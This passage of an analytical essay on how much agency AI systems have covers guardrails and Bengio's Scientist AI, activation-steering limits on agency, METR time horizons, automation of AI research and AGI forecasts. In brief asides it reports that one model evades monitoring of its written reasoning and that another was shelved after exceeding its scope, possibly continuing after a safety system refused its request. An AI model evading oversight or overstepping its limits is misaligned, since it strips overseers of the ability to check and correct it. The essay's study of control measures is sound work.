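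A guardrail of this kind answers Gwern's economic argument better than a human approver does, because software could check an action about as quickly as the agent proposes it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate layer would compare them with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. The system would still include an agent, but its agency would be restricted, and a non-agent would enforce one of the limits.

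The 2026 paper also argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 such errors and each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰. Real errors might share a cause, so the argument depends on training not pushing the Predictor towards coordinated errors.

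Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing a working Predictor. They list requirements for the step that turns ordinary text into labelled statements, but don't give a finished algorithm. So Scientist AI is a detailed design with a conditional safety argument, and nobody yet knows whether a full version could compete with today's agents.

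A Predictor might also become agentic. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, do what it recommends, report the result and ask again. Adding that loop takes little code, and companies would face the commercial pressure to add it that Gwern described. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only solution to such races, and hope that countries would find it easier to agree if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents.

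### Turning agency down inside a model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose allowing agents but limiting how agentic they are. They divide agency into three parts: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking), and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

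They propose to measure and adjust each part through a model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text. Researchers would first record these numbers while the model works through suitable scenarios, then look for a direction, v, that separates, say, persistent from unpersistent behaviour. While the model runs, software would replace its activations h with

h + αv,

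where α sets the strength and direction of the change. A "slider" would let the operator choose the target level, and a second probe would check whether the model had reached it. Earlier researchers used a similar method to detect and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age and education.

If this worked, regulators could set different limits for hospitals and shops, ban agents above some ceiling, and require tests before release. Insurers could charge more to cover more agentic systems. Looking inside the model could also help when its outputs are misleading. thezvi notes that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

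Boddy and Joseph say their approach still needs testing, and they report no experiment showing that the sliders control a working agent. They suggest that an agent for critical infrastructure could have low independence but high goal persistence, to make it reliable. That combination is debatable, because OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models and also exceeded its scope. The persistence that helps an agent keep working when a pump fails may also lead it to keep trying after a safety system refuses its request.

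Internal sliders also wouldn't limit efficacy. An agent with every slider set near the bottom could still empty the shop's account with one mistaken payment. The sliders might complement limits on tools and spending, but couldn't replace them.

### How long a task can a model complete?

None of these proposals has kept developers at the lower levels, so the speed of the move upwards matters. The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. Fox explains how it is calculated in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

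A simple curve of this kind is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists several horizons for the company's models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a newer horizon for GPT-6 Astra, citing The Information.

| Model | Date | Length of task |
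|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A year later | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A year after that | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

METR's first analysis, covering 2019 to 2025, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates are close to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, described growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computing budgets. Faisal's account of the November update also gives 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't appeared in this measure by then.

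The longest horizons are the least certain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with that version. If a model solves nearly every task, its results reveal little about where it would start to fail.

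A few results can also change the estimate. If a test had only four tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success would raise a model's score on them from 50% to 75%. If the estimated human times were twice the real ones, the estimated horizon could also be twice as long as it should be. But the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so an error of that size needn't change the trend much.

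*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for general agency, which needs that kind of judgement.

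### Why a 50% success rate isn't enough

Anthropic says models can "reliably" complete tasks of the lengths it lists, but models fail half the time at those lengths, and few employers would call an employee with that record reliable.

| Success rate the employer needs | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |

The last row is imprecise because a test with a few hundred tasks can't measure 99% reliability well. But the table shows how a model with a long horizon can still need supervision on a job that takes an hour. How much supervision it needs also depends on whether its failures can be detected. A coding agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful if tests catch every faulty program, since it can try again. But an agent that decides refunds is worthless if half its decisions are wrong and nobody can tell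 which.

Real work is harder still for agents. OpenAI has published success rates for agents on its own researchers' tasks, summarised in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

With a 40-hour horizon and b at 1, a model should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks and 87% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about half those rates. The comparison is rough, because the researchers probably used several models and may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users.

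In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's benchmark is badly misleading about real work. He says the longest tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success lengthened far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. In his view, benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

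Naam and METR could both be partly right, judging by OpenAI's four percentages. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon grows from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 17. The agents improved most on long tasks that they used to fail, so the curve became flatter.

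Two points are far too few to test the curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation is a reason to check which success rate a chart uses. Systems may quickly get better at producing a first draft of a research project yet make very little progress toward doing short tasks reliably enough that nobody has to check them.

### How much of the work AI leads

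A model might be capable of a task that nobody gives it, so its capability doesn't show how much work AI systems are doing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own AI research and development. The index sorts work into levels according to how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

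The rise is large, but Anthropic had its own models do the rating, and they may overestimate how much another Claude model contributed. If Anthropic also changed the rating model between the two months, part of the increase could come from the new model giving higher ratings. An outside team could check this by having people rate a random sample from both months without knowing which month each item came from.

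An agent can write nearly all of a program without leading the project. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, but people often chose what to build.

An Anthropic experiment illustrates the difference. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap was closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, so this is very capable restricted agency on the five-level scale.

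METR, an outside organization, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work.

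METR's access makes this better evidence than a company's own index, though it is not fully independent. Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a colleague's decision or an available computer.

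The situation at OpenAI looks similar. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, thezvi reports. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the company's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. It also says that the average researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour "workdays" each day, up from 0.5. One person cannot watch 45 hours of work in a day, so researchers must be supervising by results, even if they still choose the goals.

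### How many firms use agents

AI companies are unusual employers because they get the newest models first, their staff know how to use them, and much of their work is code that a computer can test. Adoption at these companies therefore doesn't show how adoption will go elsewhere.

In August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

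The 40% figure is weak evidence of how much agency these systems have. One firm might use the word "agent" for a chatbot that looks up orders, and another for software that pays suppliers. A company can also count as scaling up agents if one department uses them for one task. To find out how far firms have moved up the scale, researchers would have to ask them what their agents can change without approval.

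These measurements can change at different speeds. Suppose a new model doubles the length of refund cases that the shop's agent can handle. The shop might take six months to test it and another year before raising the £50 limit. Capability has doubled, but the agent's share of the work has hardly changed. A survey would count the shop as a user both before and after.

### Forecasts of general agency

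Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. Metaculus is a website where people submit and update forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
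| *AI 2027* | AI systems code better than the best human engineers, then take over AI research | One scenario, not a median | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" system passes a conversation test, language and maths tests, and learns an old video game | One system must do everything | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" system passes a harder conversation test, broad exams and a programming test, and assembles a model car | One system must do everything | October 2032 |
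| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | This happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |

None of these is quite a forecast of general agency, which requires a system to pursue open-ended goals and choose its own subgoals. A chatbot that also plays a video game could meet Metaculus's definition of a weakly general system. The institute's definition is much more demanding, but a system could outperform most lawyers at every task a client set without deciding which clients to take.

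The last two rows apply only if AGI exists before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, and their median date if it happens is 2050. If these figures were one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be about 40%, and AGI would become more likely than not only after 2050.

The table can be used to roughly separate the effect of definitions from that of expected speed. Much the same people answered the two Metaculus questions, so the four-year gap between them comes mainly from the definitions. Experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so the three-year gap between them comes from different expectations. The gap of 15 to 18 years between the harder Metaculus question and the institute's survey has both causes. The institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, which is harder to meet than a set of exams, but the Metaculus question also requires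 physical work. The definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the institute's panel probably expects much slower progress.

METR's trend gives another way to compare the two effects. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and b is 1. The table shows when a model could complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Required success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
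|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| 80% | End of 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 99% | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays the projected date by two to four years. Assuming a slower trend delays it by one and a half to three and a half years. The choice of success rate can therefore change the date about as much as the choice of trend. These dates aren't predictions of general agency, since nobody has shown that the trend holds for year-long tasks, and somebody else may still set the goal of such a task.

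The main disagreement is over whether progress will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi interprets METR's report on Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

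METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Its index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real improvement. Naam adds that agents at OpenAI still fail most tasks of four to eight hours. The timelines in TheZvi and *AI 2027* will hold only if models' judgement, which is now lacking, improves quickly or if AI research needs less judgement than people think.

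Anthropic leans towards the second possibility, arguing that large new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for improving an existing kind of model, but less convincing for general agency in a shop, a hospital or a government, where people often disagree about what counts as a fix.

Recent benchmark results are also a problem for forecasters who expect slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said the results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do at work, but someone who expected much lower scores by now should probably forecast earlier dates.

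### Do the levels arrive in order?

AI systems have not strictly followed the order of the five-level scale, which runs from search engines through classifiers, chatbots and agents to general agents. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Both were narrow agents, built years before language models could write a convincing letter. According to Gwern, YouTube went from predicting the next video to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning, with no generation stage in between.

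Games suited early agents because a program such as AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself. The shop can't run millions of real returns departments to see which keeps its customers, so an agent for that job needs to know a lot about couriers, customers and law before it starts. Language models get much of this knowledge by learning to predict text. Restricted agency was therefore possible without generation, but generation has been the main route to agents that can work in many domains.

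The order fits better when one organisation hands over one kind of work. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator wrote that it is natural to build software that answers a question, then turn it into a tool, and finally let it act alone once it is reliable. He added that he had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors. Similarly, Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied snippets from chatbots until 2025, then let agents edit files, and later let them run code and delegate work to other agents.

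Even then, an organisation doesn't have to keep moving up the scale. The shop could let an agent pay claims for broken vases, go back to using AI only for drafts when a claim is disputed, and use only a search engine for questions about the law.
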